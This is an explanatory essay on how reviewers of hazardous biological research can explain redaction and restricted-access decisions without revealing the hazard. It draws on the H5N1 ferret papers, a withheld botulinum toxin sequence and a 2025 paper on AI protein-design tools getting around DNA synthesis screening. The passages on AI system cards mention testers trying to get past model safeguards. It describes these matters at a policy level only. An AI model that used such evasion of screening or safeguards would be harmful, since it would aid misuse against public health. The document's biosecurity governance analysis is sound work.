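# Explaining security reviews of hazardous research without revealing the hazard: biosecurity practice and AI system cards

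## What is review reasoning, and how does it differ from the hazardous details?

A security review of research examines whether someone could use the work to cause serious harm and, if so, what to do about it. In the life sciences, universities, funding agencies, journal editors and government advisory boards carry out these reviews, some before the experiments begin and others once the paper is ready. AI developers now do something similar before releasing a model, testing whether it could help a user make a biological or chemical weapon. Reviewers can release the work in full, cut passages, limit who sees it, or withhold it.

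People outside the review want to know why the reviewers reached their decision. If the reviewers announce only that experts examined the work and found it acceptable, readers cannot tell whether the experts were the right ones, whether they disagreed, or whether they considered any alternatives. Publishing everything the reviewers read would let readers check the decision, but it would also give the dangerous details to anyone who wanted them.

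Review reasoning is the account of how reviewers reached a decision to publish, redact, restrict or release. It differs from the hazardous content they reviewed, but it is hard to know how much of the reasoning they can publish without also revealing that content.

### Dual-use research and information hazards

In the United States, "dual use" first meant research with both civilian and military applications, such as nuclear physics, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The label is too broad for biology, because almost any biological finding could be used for harm as well as good. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government set up in 2005 to advise it on such work, therefore defined a narrower category called dual-use research of concern (DURC). DURC is life-science research that can reasonably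 be expected, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel.

The most important word in that definition is "directly". The US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) explains that the misuse must need "no, or only minor, modification" of what the research provides, and that the threat must be significant. It also explains that an outcome can be reasonably expected if scientists in the field should think it has a non-trivial likelihood. They need not be confident of it, though an outcome they consider possible but highly unlikely does not qualify.

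*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the DURC rules in July with a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could do significant damage to society. DURC is still the more useful term for questions about publication, because it depends on what people could do with the knowledge. The newer policy also reflects that concern by listing an "information hazard" among the kinds of damage it covers.

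The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable person could work out alone, such as using fission to make a bomb.

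With an attention hazard, the harm comes from drawing people's attention to an idea or fact, even one that is already published. Bostrom argues that a would-be attacker faces an enormous search, because there are countless ways to do harm and most would work poorly. Anyone who publicly singles out the effective ones does part of that search for the attacker. So repeating information may be unsafe even if it is already public.

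Bostrom catalogued these hazards but expressly did not estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Reviewers can use his typology to identify hazards, but it isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

### Redaction and tiered access

Reviewers can do more than approve or reject a paper. *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of tools excerpted from a framework that the NSABB proposed in 2007, divides the decision into content, timing and distribution. On content, reviewers can leave the paper as it is, ask for explanatory context, or ask for a modified version. On timing, they can recommend immediate release or a delay until an agreed endpoint. On distribution, they can set no limit, restrict the work to people who need to know it, or recommend against making it public. They can combine these options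 as the case requires.

Redaction means removing specific passages or data from a document before releasing the rest. It is one way to produce the board's modified version, and it works best when the dangerous material separates cleanly from the useful science. It suits data hazards much better than idea hazards, because deleting a sequence removes the data but not the idea.

Tiered access means releasing different levels of detail to different audiences and checking who receives the more sensitive levels. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews with unnamed biosecurity specialists by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, one expert described routinely giving factual detail to national security professionals, a more generic account to the wider biosecurity community, and perhaps no mention of misuse to the general public. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis,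 Millett and colleagues (2018) also suggested verifying who obtains particular information, as one of several options between complete openness and complete secrecy. The NSABB was more guarded about how far this would go in practice, and noted that most scientific journals do not consider limiting distribution.

### The six parts of a review

To compare what different reviewers disclose, we can divide a review into six parts: the reviewers, the criteria (the questions or standards they use to assess the work), the options they consider, their judgement and any dissent, any conditions they impose, and their evidence. The evidence includes the work itself and whatever else the reviewers learned about its risks and benefits.

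An invented case shows what each part might contain. A university laboratory submits a paper on a pathogen to a journal. The researchers were studying why a standard treatment sometimes fails, and in the process they produced a variant that resists it. Their paper reports the finding and describes how they made the variant. The journal's editor asks a panel for advice, and the panel later publishes a statement.

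| Part of the review | What the panel could publish |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | The names and fields of seven members. An eighth stood aside because she had worked with the authors. |
| Criteria | Is the information new? Could someone misuse it directly? How much skill and equipment would that take? Do countermeasures exist? What would doctors and other scientists gain? |
| Options considered | Full publication; publication with added context; removal of the method; delay until a second treatment is ready; full text for vetted laboratories only; no publication. |
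| Judgement | Five to two for publishing without the method. The majority thought that the method would save a misuser a great deal of work, and that most readers could use the finding without it. The two dissenters wanted full publication, because a laboratory outside the vetted group might be the one to find a new treatment. |
| Conditions | The authors supply the method to vetted laboratories on request. The panel looks at the case again in a year, or sooner if a second treatment arrives. |
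| Evidence | A description only: the full manuscript, the laboratory's records, and notes on possible misuse by two security specialists. The contents stay with the panel. |

The table gives readers enough information to dispute the decision without helping anyone make the variant. A reader might think that seven people were too few, that the dissenters had the better argument, or that a year is too long to wait.

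The hazard is mostly in the evidence because the evidence is about the pathogen, while the other parts are about people and choices. One rough test is to imagine the same panel reviewing another dangerous pathogen. Its criteria, its list of options and most of the wording of its judgement would hardly change. The method and the specialists' notes would be useless for the new case because they are specific to the first pathogen, which also makes them valuable to someone planning misuse.

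The division between review reasoning and hazardous details is not perfect, because a panel that justifies its judgement more fully reveals more of the evidence behind it. Lewis and colleagues argued that when a misuse requires several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, since revealing it removes the most difficulty. The invented panel can write that the method would save a misuser a lot of work, but if it also names the step that saves the work, it has probably published the most sensitive fact in the file. The finding that the method saves work is also an idea hazard, which the panel has deliberately disclosed.

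Not all evidence is dangerous. A panel can usually state whether another treatment exists, for instance, and often what kind of misuser it had in mind. The kind of misuser matters because, as Lewis and colleagues pointed out, the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a potential bioterrorist does. A panel worried about states and a panel worried about individuals could therefore read the same paper and reasonably disagree.

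Readers most need to know whether a gap is material, meaning that the missing passage would change their view of the document's conclusion. Suppose one of the specialists had written that a well-known textbook already contains most of the method. The panel could omit the textbook's name without misleading anyone, but omitting the whole opinion would hide the best argument against the panel's own decision.

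### System cards, risk reports and capability thresholds

AI developers face a version of the same problem. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, its safeguards and the decision to release it. A risk report is a longer argument about how much risk a developer's models pose, and developers sometimes publish it with redactions. Both refer to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

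In biology and chemistry, the relevant capability is generally uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A developer might measure it by asking the model hard questions about biological work, or by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

All six parts of a review have a counterpart here. The reviewers may work inside or outside the company, and the thresholds supply at least some of the criteria. The options range from general release, through release with extra safeguards or to selected customers, to no release. The developer reaches a judgement and may attach conditions. The evidence consists of the test questions, the model's answers and the experts' marks, and it puts the developer in the same position as the invented panel. If the model gave real help with one stage of a dangerous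 task, a reader of the system card needs to know how serious that was, but a full description of the stage and the help would itself be hazardous. AI testing adds another kind of sensitive detail, because testers try to get past a model's safeguards and a record of what worked would help anyone who wanted to do the same.

US biosecurity policy gives developers little guidance on how to handle this. The government's 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models and software, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern".

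### Reasons for and against publishing the reasoning

The simplest reason to share review reasoning is accountability. People who hold research back have power over its authors and over everyone who might have used it, and they use that power based on information that others cannot see. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours complained that a few people in biosecurity had gained a great deal of influence this way, and that their error rate, where the expert could check it, did not justify so much trust. This is one anonymous opinion, and other experts in the same collection were much more worried about disclosure than about secrecy. But outsiders who see none of the reasoning cannot tell whether the complaint is fair.

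Publication also allows people to correct errors. The same expert suspected that colleagues' threat models, their pictures of who might attack and how, contained severe mistakes, but didn't have enough information to identify them. When a panel states its reasons, outsiders can check them. For example, if it withholds a method because no treatment exists, someone who knows of a treatment can write in. Missing information also makes it hard to judge the review system as a whole. A National Academies committee counted six manuscripts that the NSABB reviewed between 2005 and 2012. Some people thought the small number meant there was little to worry about, while others thought it meant problematic papers were being missed. The committee could not say who was right, because nobody collects figures across journals on the papers that editors reject or change for security reasons.

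Published reasons could also help make decisions more consistent between cases. The NSABB wrote its tools partly so that different people would decide similar cases in similar ways. Almost two decades later, the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledged that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such research, and that journals' voluntary efforts remain uneven. Published reasons would let a second panel see what threshold the first applied, and let an author who was treated more harshly point to the difference.

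Official bodies most readily cite public trust as the reason for explaining security reviews. The US government's 2024 policy included the principle that effective oversight helps to maintain trust by showing that scientists recognise the implications of their work and act responsibly. The NSABB advised those who publish sensitive work to consider telling readers about the careful thought that went into the decision. Followed alone, that advice produces a statement very close to "experts reviewed this". Readers would have some grounds for trust if the explanation also listed the rejected options and described the dissent.

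The main reason against explaining a review is that the explanation may help a misuser. Another of the experts in the 80,000 Hours collection described colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining exactly how to misuse the first. A conscientious justification for withholding research can come to resemble that second paper, because the obvious way to show that a danger is real is to explain how the harm would happen. Leaving out the technical detail does not remove the worry. A third expert, concerned mainly about attention hazards, thought that the most dangerous information is sometimes the bare acknowledgement that a harm is possible, as it was with the atomic bomb in the early 1940s. On that view, even the invented panel's careful statement carries a risk, since a stranger can learn from it which paper to look at.

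## What did reviewers of the 2011–2012 bird flu papers tell the public?

In late 2011 the NSABB had to decide how much the public should learn about two bird flu experiments. Its members explained their reasoning twice, first when they recommended redacting both papers and again in the spring of 2012, when they recommended publishing them. Enough documents are public to compare what the board disclosed with what some members later said about the process.

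H5N1 is a strain of influenza that spreads easily among birds and rarely infects people, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. Scientists did not know whether it could ever spread through the air between mammals. Two US government-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, modified the virus and found that it could spread that way between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a model for people. The results gave health officials reason to prepare for such a virus to emerge naturally, but the papers might also show someone how to make one.

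### How the papers reached the board

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature* in October 2011, according to a press statement from the NSABB (2012). The Congressional Research Service reported in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 briefing for the US Congress, that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, did not realise until then that the results were dual-use. The government asked the NSABB to assess both papers. The Congressional Research Service dates the first review to October, while the National Academies say the board received the papers in November.

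The NSABB advises the Department of Health and Human Services, which has no authority over publishers, so each recommendation was a request that the journals could refuse.

NIH announced the board's first recommendations on 20 December 2011. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to add text on the public health benefits and on their safety measures. The health department agreed, and the government began working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), a workshop summary, reprints the announcement and most later official statements.

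NIH's announcement gave the decision and a brief reason for it. It did not give the vote or explain how the members had weighed the danger against the benefits.

### The members' own explanation

Six weeks later the members gave their reasons under their own names. *Science* published their article, *Adaptations of avian flu virus are a cause for concern*, online on 31 January 2012, and *Nature* published a version in its 9 February issue. The Hindu noted in *Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers* (2012) that this was the first time members had gone on record with their reasons. The *Science* version lists 22 members and where they worked.

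Berns, Casadevall and colleagues (2012) disclosed that the board had been unanimous. The members found the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication. They worried that the details would help "some person, organization, or government" to develop similar viruses for harmful purposes. They still wanted the journals to publish the basic result, so that countries could prepare in case such a virus arose naturally. They acknowledged that their recommendation had no precedent in the life sciences and that setting one could itself do harm.

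Readers could argue with this explanation, which they could hardly do with the December announcement. The explanation is weakest in describing who might misuse the research. The members wrote that any assessment of the risk must consider the intent and capability of people who wish to do harm, but they did not say which people worried them. Their fear is difficult to dispute because it covers both individuals and governments.

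The members also wrote, in a factual claim that became important later, that in one of the experiments the virus had become transmissible between mammals and remained highly pathogenic, meaning it still caused severe disease.

### Why nobody built a channel for vetted scientists

The plan was to redact the papers and give the missing details only to scientists who needed them to track the virus or work on vaccines, but the government had no mechanism for sharing them selectively. The editors of both journals reserved judgement until the government explained how the sharing would work, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

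The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to discuss the problem, including some directly involved in the research. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, because public health laboratories needed the findings urgently and nobody could set up a scheme for distributing the redacted details in time. Someone would have to run the scheme, decide who qualified, and keep the details confidential after they had gone to laboratories in many countries.

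Participants also objected that neither team had used novel methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the redacted details. If they were right, redaction would mainly have hindered less skilled misusers while making legitimate scientists wait for access.

Restricting the results also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, WHO member states adopted an agreement under which countries share samples of influenza viruses and in return share in the benefits of the research. The Congressional Research Service warned that some of these countries might see restricted results as a breach of the agreement and become less willing to send samples.

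Export-control laws added an obstacle that the board does not seem to have foreseen. These laws limit the international transfer of technology with weapons uses, and they can cover information as well as equipment. GBH's radio report *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explained that basic research is normally exempt, but loses the exemption if scientists agree to limit access to the results for any reason. Both teams had reluctantly agreed to limited distribution, so US and Dutch controls took effect while the papers were on hold, and the scientists could no longer freely discuss the details with colleagues abroad.

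The board's request for secrecy had therefore created a legal barrier to the selective sharing it wanted. At the board's own meeting in March, foreign experts could read the revised papers only after the US and Dutch governments had issued special export licences, and they had to return their paper copies afterwards.

The health department eventually rejected restricted distribution of these papers as infeasible. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal investment might overcome the obstacles in future, since the government already vets scientists who want to handle certain dangerous pathogens.

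### The second review and the votes

The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012 to review revised versions of both papers. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but not in the form he had written it.

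This time the board stated a general test. It supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant, near-term risk to public health, or unless the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. The majority concluded that the revised papers passed this test. In the majority's view, the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between ferrets. This contradicted the January article, so the majority had changed its mind about a fact as well as policy.

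The majority also saw more benefit than before. New information about the virus in the field suggested that knowing specific mutations could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. The majority feared, too, that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect public health.

The six dissenters disagreed about both the danger and the benefit. They thought Fouchier's modified viruses appeared as pathogenic as the original strain, and that his paper would enable misuse in the near term. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains. On the benefits, they doubted that surveillance systems could detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and they thought too much attention to the laboratory mutations might distract officials from more important natural ones.

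The board attached two conditions to its advice on Fouchier's paper: he was to make several scientific clarifications, and he was not to add information that would enable someone to build a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between mammals. The second condition describes the forbidden information by what it would make possible, without hinting at its content, and is a useful model for anyone who has to explain a redaction.

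The board said the new material consisted of the revised papers, unpublished epidemiological data and a classified security briefing. Outsiders could check the majority's reading of the papers once the journals had published them. The claim about surveillance was harder to check because it rested partly on field data that the board did not summarise. The board disclosed nothing from the briefing, including whether it had made members more or less worried. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the board also did not say how much weight it had given each consideration.

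The report also leaves out a constraint that mattered to at least one member. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told the radio reporter that officials had informed members in March that a system for sharing the details with only some people was impossible. That seemed to leave a choice between full publication and none. The board wrote in its report that such a system was urgently needed and legally complicated, but not that officials had already ruled it out. Readers would conclude that the majority had come to see the papers as safer and more useful, when some of them may have voted for publication partly because they had lost the option they preferred in December.

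The US government accepted the advice within weeks. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) announced that he and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, agreed that the journals should publish both papers. The statement is dated 19 April on NIH's page and 20 April in the workshop summary. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in the first week of May. HealthDay's *U.S. gives green light to publish controversial bird flu* (2012) reported that *Science* was holding Fouchier's paper until the Dutch government finished reviewing it under export-control law. *Science* later published the revised paper.

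### The Osterholm letter

After its March meeting, the board issued a short statement before the public got the full report. The statement mentioned new evidence but did not elaborate on it, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Two weeks later, a dissenter's account of the meeting reached the press.

Michael Osterholm, who directed the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy at the University of Minnesota, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. On 12 April he wrote a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, and copied the rest of the board. The news departments of *Science* and *Nature* received it by anonymous email, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. The letter was public by 13 April. Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles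 U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that Osterholm had not released it himself.

Osterholm wrote that NIH officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he added that he was not suggesting a sinister motive. CIDRAP News, which his own centre publishes, quoted his complaints at length in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He objected that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them, and that nobody from frontline surveillance of the virus spoke about whether the data would help. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard, partly because it did not cover careless or rogue scientists who might repeat the work without proper precautions.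 He also thought the board had only postponed the problem until the next such paper.

Patterson replied on 25 April, and her letter became public in early May. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she denied that NIH had designed the agenda to produce a particular outcome. She wrote that Osterholm had received a draft on 21 March and had not commented on it, and that one official each from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented surveillance and control. She also wrote that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful, but that she could not discuss its contents.

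Outsiders cannot settle some of this dispute. Osterholm said he had recommended several independent experts whom NIH did not invite, while Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. Outsiders also cannot judge the quality of a classified briefing, on which one member's account conflicts with the reported opinion of others. Patterson's answer on conflicts of interest is less satisfying. Osterholm had complained about the outside experts who briefed the board, but she replied that the government chooses the board's members for their expertise and impartiality.

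NIH released the board's full report on 14 April, the day after the letter appeared. Observers had expected NIH to wait for Sebelius's decision, and several members told CTV News that they had not had a chance to approve the final wording. The leak may have hastened the release, but the timing could also be a coincidence, because Collins wrote on 14 April that the board had submitted its final recommendations only the day before.

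### How the case scores on the six parts of a review

The scores below cover the official disclosures from December 2011 to April 2012. They leave out what the public learned from the leak and from interviews.

| Part of the review | What the board or government disclosed | What they left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | The names and workplaces of the 22 members who signed the January article | Who voted which way in March; the names of the outside experts | Partial |
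| Criteria | A balance of harm and benefit in January; an explicit test for publication in March | How much each consideration counted | Good |
| Options considered | Redaction with restricted access; full publication | That officials had ruled out restricted access before the March vote | Partial |
| Judgement and dissent | A unanimous recommendation in December; votes of 18–0 and 12–6 in March, with reasons from both sides | Any criticism of the process by the dissenters | Good |
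| Conditions | Added text on safety and benefits; clarifications to Fouchier's paper; a limit on further detail | Which clarifications the board wanted | Good |
| Evidence | The kinds of material that members saw | The field data and the whole security briefing | Poor, mostly for good reason |

The official record is most informative about the board's judgement. The board printed the minority's argument next to the majority's, in enough detail for a reader to see that they disagreed about how dangerous the modified viruses were, without giving the experimental methods. The record's failure to say that restricted access was unavailable is harder to excuse, because saying so would have revealed nothing about the virus.

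### Did publishing the reasons help?

The dates give little reason to credit the January article with the better-informed decision in March. On 20 January, before the article appeared, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the work, and NIH mentioned that the WHO was already organising an international meeting. The people who changed the board's mind in February and March had read the full papers and seen unpublished data, so they did not need the published reasons to find fault with the first decision.

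The December announcement is more likely to have helped. It revealed that the plan depended on a channel for vetted scientists, and the journal editors promptly asked how that channel would work. The plan eventually failed because no one had an answer. Publishing the proposed conditions exposed a practical flaw that the members had missed or had trusted the government to fix.

The January article did help the public judge the board. Because the members had stated in it that one virus remained highly pathogenic, readers could see in April that the majority no longer believed this and that six members still did. Whether the second decision was better than the first depends on how many people could have misused the details and how much the details helped surveillance, and the board published no estimate of either.

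Some of this publicity surely drew attention to the hazard. When government advisers call a result unusually dangerous and compare their position to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s, they do part of an attacker's search, as Bostrom described. But the attention began earlier. Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, an online timeline and a weak source, dates reports on Fouchier's work in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* to September 2011, before NIH asked the board for a review. The December request for redaction then made it clear to everyone that the methods were worth having. By the time the members explained themselves, a would-be misuser had little more to learn from the explanation, so it probably drew little extra attention to the hazard.

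The leaked letter revealed more unpublished science. In it, Osterholm mentioned another laboratory result that Fouchier had described at the closed meeting, and news outlets repeated it. Osterholm had no reason to leave the result out, because he was writing to officials and colleagues who were entitled to know about it. If the board had invited him to write a dissent for publication, someone could have removed that passage first without much weakening his criticisms of the meeting.

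## How have journals explained redacted findings and restricted data?

Journal editors sometimes publish an editorial alongside sensitive research to explain why they published it. Most of these editorials defend publishing the research in full, so editors have had little practice at explaining why information was left out. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* reported the discovery of a new botulinum toxin but left out its gene sequence. In 2025 *Science* published a paper on AI and DNA screening whose most sensitive data are available only to people who apply for them. The 2025 arrangement resolves many of the questions left open in 2013.

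### Editorials that defended full publication

In October 2005, *Science* published experiments on a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused the twentieth century's deadliest influenza pandemic. The NSABB had supported publication, and the biologist Phillip Sharp argued in an accompanying editorial that the benefits of the work outweighed the risk of misuse.

Earlier that year the US health department had asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. After a delay the journal published the paper in full, with an editorial by Bruce Alberts, the academy's president. Alberts argued that the facts a terrorist would want were already easy to find, and that the analysis would help people protect the food supply. Michael Imperiale and David Relman, both former NSABB members, later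 told the National Academies that this case was particularly important because the work was purely theoretical. People who do such modelling usually work outside the laboratories that routinely review research for security.

Readers can check an editorial like Alberts's because they have the whole paper. They can see which facts the paper used and find out whether those facts were already public, though that would not settle whether it was safe to collect them in one place, which is the worry behind attention hazards. When editors redact a paper, they ask readers to accept a reason without seeing the material it concerns.

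Early in 2013, Martin Hirsch of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a comment explaining the journal's decision to print a bird flu paper in full. That October, he and David Hooper explained why the journal was leaving out the sequence of a toxin.

### The toxin published without its sequence

Some bacteria make botulinum toxin, which paralyses people and can kill them. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, which contain antibodies that neutralise the toxin. The toxin has several types, and an antitoxin for one may not work against another. Scientists knew of seven types, A to G, when Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth in two papers on 7 October 2013. They wrote that its gene sequence differed substantially from those of the other seven, and that the existing antitoxins did not neutralise it.

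The journal normally required authors to deposit such a sequence in a public database. Arnon's team asked to withhold the sequence because it might help an attacker obtain the toxin, and the journal waived its rule. Arnon had led a 2001 medical review of botulinum toxin as a biological weapon.

*Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013), an editorial in *mBio*, describes how the decision came about. The researchers who wrote the toxin papers raised the concern themselves. Members of the US government were consulted, but the NSABB took no part. The editorial's six writers knew of no formal review by the departments that enforce export controls, and they thought this might still cause trouble. They also knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had redacted a paper for security reasons.

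The journal agreed to omit the sequence because, as its editorial put it in a passage quoted by Lewis and colleagues, "no antitoxins as yet have been developed" against the new toxin. This was a good reason to give in public. It didn't add to the danger, since the papers already reported that existing antitoxins failed. It also implied that the restriction should end once a working antitoxin existed. Readers could dispute it with evidence about antitoxins, without seeing the sequence.

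Casadevall and colleagues approved of the journal's decision to tell scientists that a new toxin existed in nature while withholding the details that a skilled person could use to produce it. They expected the restriction to be temporary because an antitoxin seemed feasible in the near to medium term. Their approval deserves somewhat less weight, though, because all six had signed the NSABB members' 2012 article defending redaction of the bird flu papers. They had recommended redaction in that case, but it was abandoned.

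They were candid about the objections. Critics of redaction, they wrote, argue that other scientists cannot reproduce a study without its data, that a paper needs its data to support its conclusions, and that openness lets people find uses nobody foresaw. They also listed practical questions that the toxin case had not answered:

- How would responsible scientists get the data, so that they could confirm the work and develop antidotes?
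- What is a responsible scientist, and who could see the sequence?
- Who would preserve the data for future generations?
- Would the restriction ever expire?

They did not think one journal could settle these matters, and called for a discussion that would include funders, drug companies and the public. But the first question was urgent, because the journal had withheld the sequence for lack of an antitoxin, and the people who might make or test one needed access to the toxin or its sequence.

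### Did withholding the sequence delay the check?

Arnon's team later shared strains of the bacterium with other laboratories. Lewis and colleagues report that these laboratories' results contradicted the team's two main claims, about how different the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked. Susan Maslanka and colleagues published the new assessment in 2015, nearly two years after the first papers. It showed that the toxin was less novel than it had seemed and that doctors could treat it with existing antitoxins.

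Withholding the sequence probably delayed part of this check. Scientists can compare sequences on a computer, so if the journal had published this one in October 2013, specialists anywhere could have seen how closely it resembled the known types. They might then have questioned the antitoxin claim much sooner.

It is less clear that the redaction delayed the antitoxin test itself. A laboratory needs toxin to test whether an antitoxin neutralises it, and the direct way to get the toxin was to get the strain, which publishing the sequence would not have supplied. The original team could also have withheld the sequence from the public and still sent strains promptly to a few qualified laboratories. The delay therefore came at least partly from slow sharing of the strain. Sharing is a separate decision from redaction, but a journal that redacts a paper without arranging access makes slow sharing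 more likely.

Lewis and colleagues blame the restriction more. They argue that it severely limited how many groups could work on treatments, and that excessive caution can therefore make it harder to assess a risk properly. They also thought the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, because even states had found toxins hard to distribute widely. On that view, the benefits of at least limited disclosure outweighed the risks. Their argument is reasonable, but they infer the delay from the limited access and do not show how long the check would have taken without the restriction.

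Paul Keim, one of the six who had praised the redaction in 2013, wrote a commentary on the new results. He argued that scientists have an ethical duty to let others counter potential harm, and that it is unethical to impede competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". In the passage that Lewis and colleagues quote, Keim accuses nobody by name, but he points to a problem that Casadevall and colleagues had not listed among their questions. A scientist who discovers a hazard may gain from being the only one able to study it, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether withholding the details is caution or self-interest.

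The case also shows how a redaction can make a mistake harder to find. The journal withheld the sequence because existing antitoxins reportedly did not work, but withholding it made that claim harder to test. An independent laboratory could have repeated the antitoxin test before publication, or the journal could have set a deadline for one to do so. Because the editors had stated their reason, however, anyone who read the later results could see that it no longer applied.

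### The 2025 paper and its tiers

The second case concerns companies that make DNA to order and check the orders for sequences that could be used to cause harm. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues at several organisations, found that AI tools for designing proteins could be used to get around some of these checks. Their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

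The team had known about the weakness for two years. In October 2023 they took a first account of it to a workshop, where Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised against distributing the paper, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The team followed the computer security custom of keeping a flaw confidential until a repair is available. They worked with the screening companies on improvements, and in about July 2024 told members of an industry consortium about the problem and the remedy together. A preprint followed in December 2024.

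The team's first manuscript for *Science* left out some sensitive material, and the peer reviewers asked for it. Horvitz explained in a Microsoft podcast that this request led the team to propose that a committee review applications for the data and software indefinitely. The team worked out the details with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from biology, and *Science* accepted the plan.

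Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, an author of the paper, described three tiers of restricted material in the podcast. The first holds the altered protein sequences, the second adds the record of how the screening tools had handled them, and the third holds the software. She and her co-authors sorted the material by how much each item would help someone who wanted to do harm, beyond what that person could already do with public tools. She said this comparison also allowed them to release more, since some details turned out to add little.

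Horvitz wrote in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty not to disclose what they receive. Alexanian said that IBBIS starts by assuming most people should get access, and looks for reasons to exclude someone. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. If the committee refuses a request, it lists its reasons and lets the applicant reply.

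This last feature is unusual, and it is useful because a refused scientist can correct a mistake, such as a misunderstanding about an employer, without making the dispute public. But other people learn nothing from a private letter. IBBIS could publish how many people applied, how many it refused for each reason and how long decisions took, without revealing restricted data. Microsoft's two accounts date from the launch and give no such figures. Those figures would be the obvious way to judge the system, since Alexanian called it a pilot and hoped that a number of people would get through.

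### What the authors said about their own hazard review

The authors disclosed more about their deliberations than the journal had about the toxin. Horvitz wrote that they consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. Alexanian described the extremes: a few people thought the possible consequences were so severe that nobody should ever share such information, and others thought nobody could build defences without it.

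Readers therefore know the criteria, the main options and the nature of the disagreement, but not how many advisers took each side or whether the government's advisers were more cautious than the scientists. The authors could have reported both without naming anyone. Microsoft's accounts also don't name the members of the access committee. This omission matters more because the committee will keep making decisions long after the authors have moved to other work.

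James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part in the project, told a meeting reported by the National Academies that reviewers of an earlier report on the work held very different opinions, depending on their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious tended to have outsized influence, because authors can end up removing information until every reviewer is satisfied. The cuts in a redacted paper may therefore reflect the views of its most cautious reviewer rather than the balance of expert opinion.

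The paper's later history supports him. Alexanian said that the *Science* version restored a lot of information that was missing from the December 2024 preprint. The peer reviewers evidently pushed for more disclosure. She also said that scientists who had read the preprint found it more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity because it contained data, which those papers had often left out for fear of information hazards. The redactions in that literature had therefore given readers less reason to believe the warnings.

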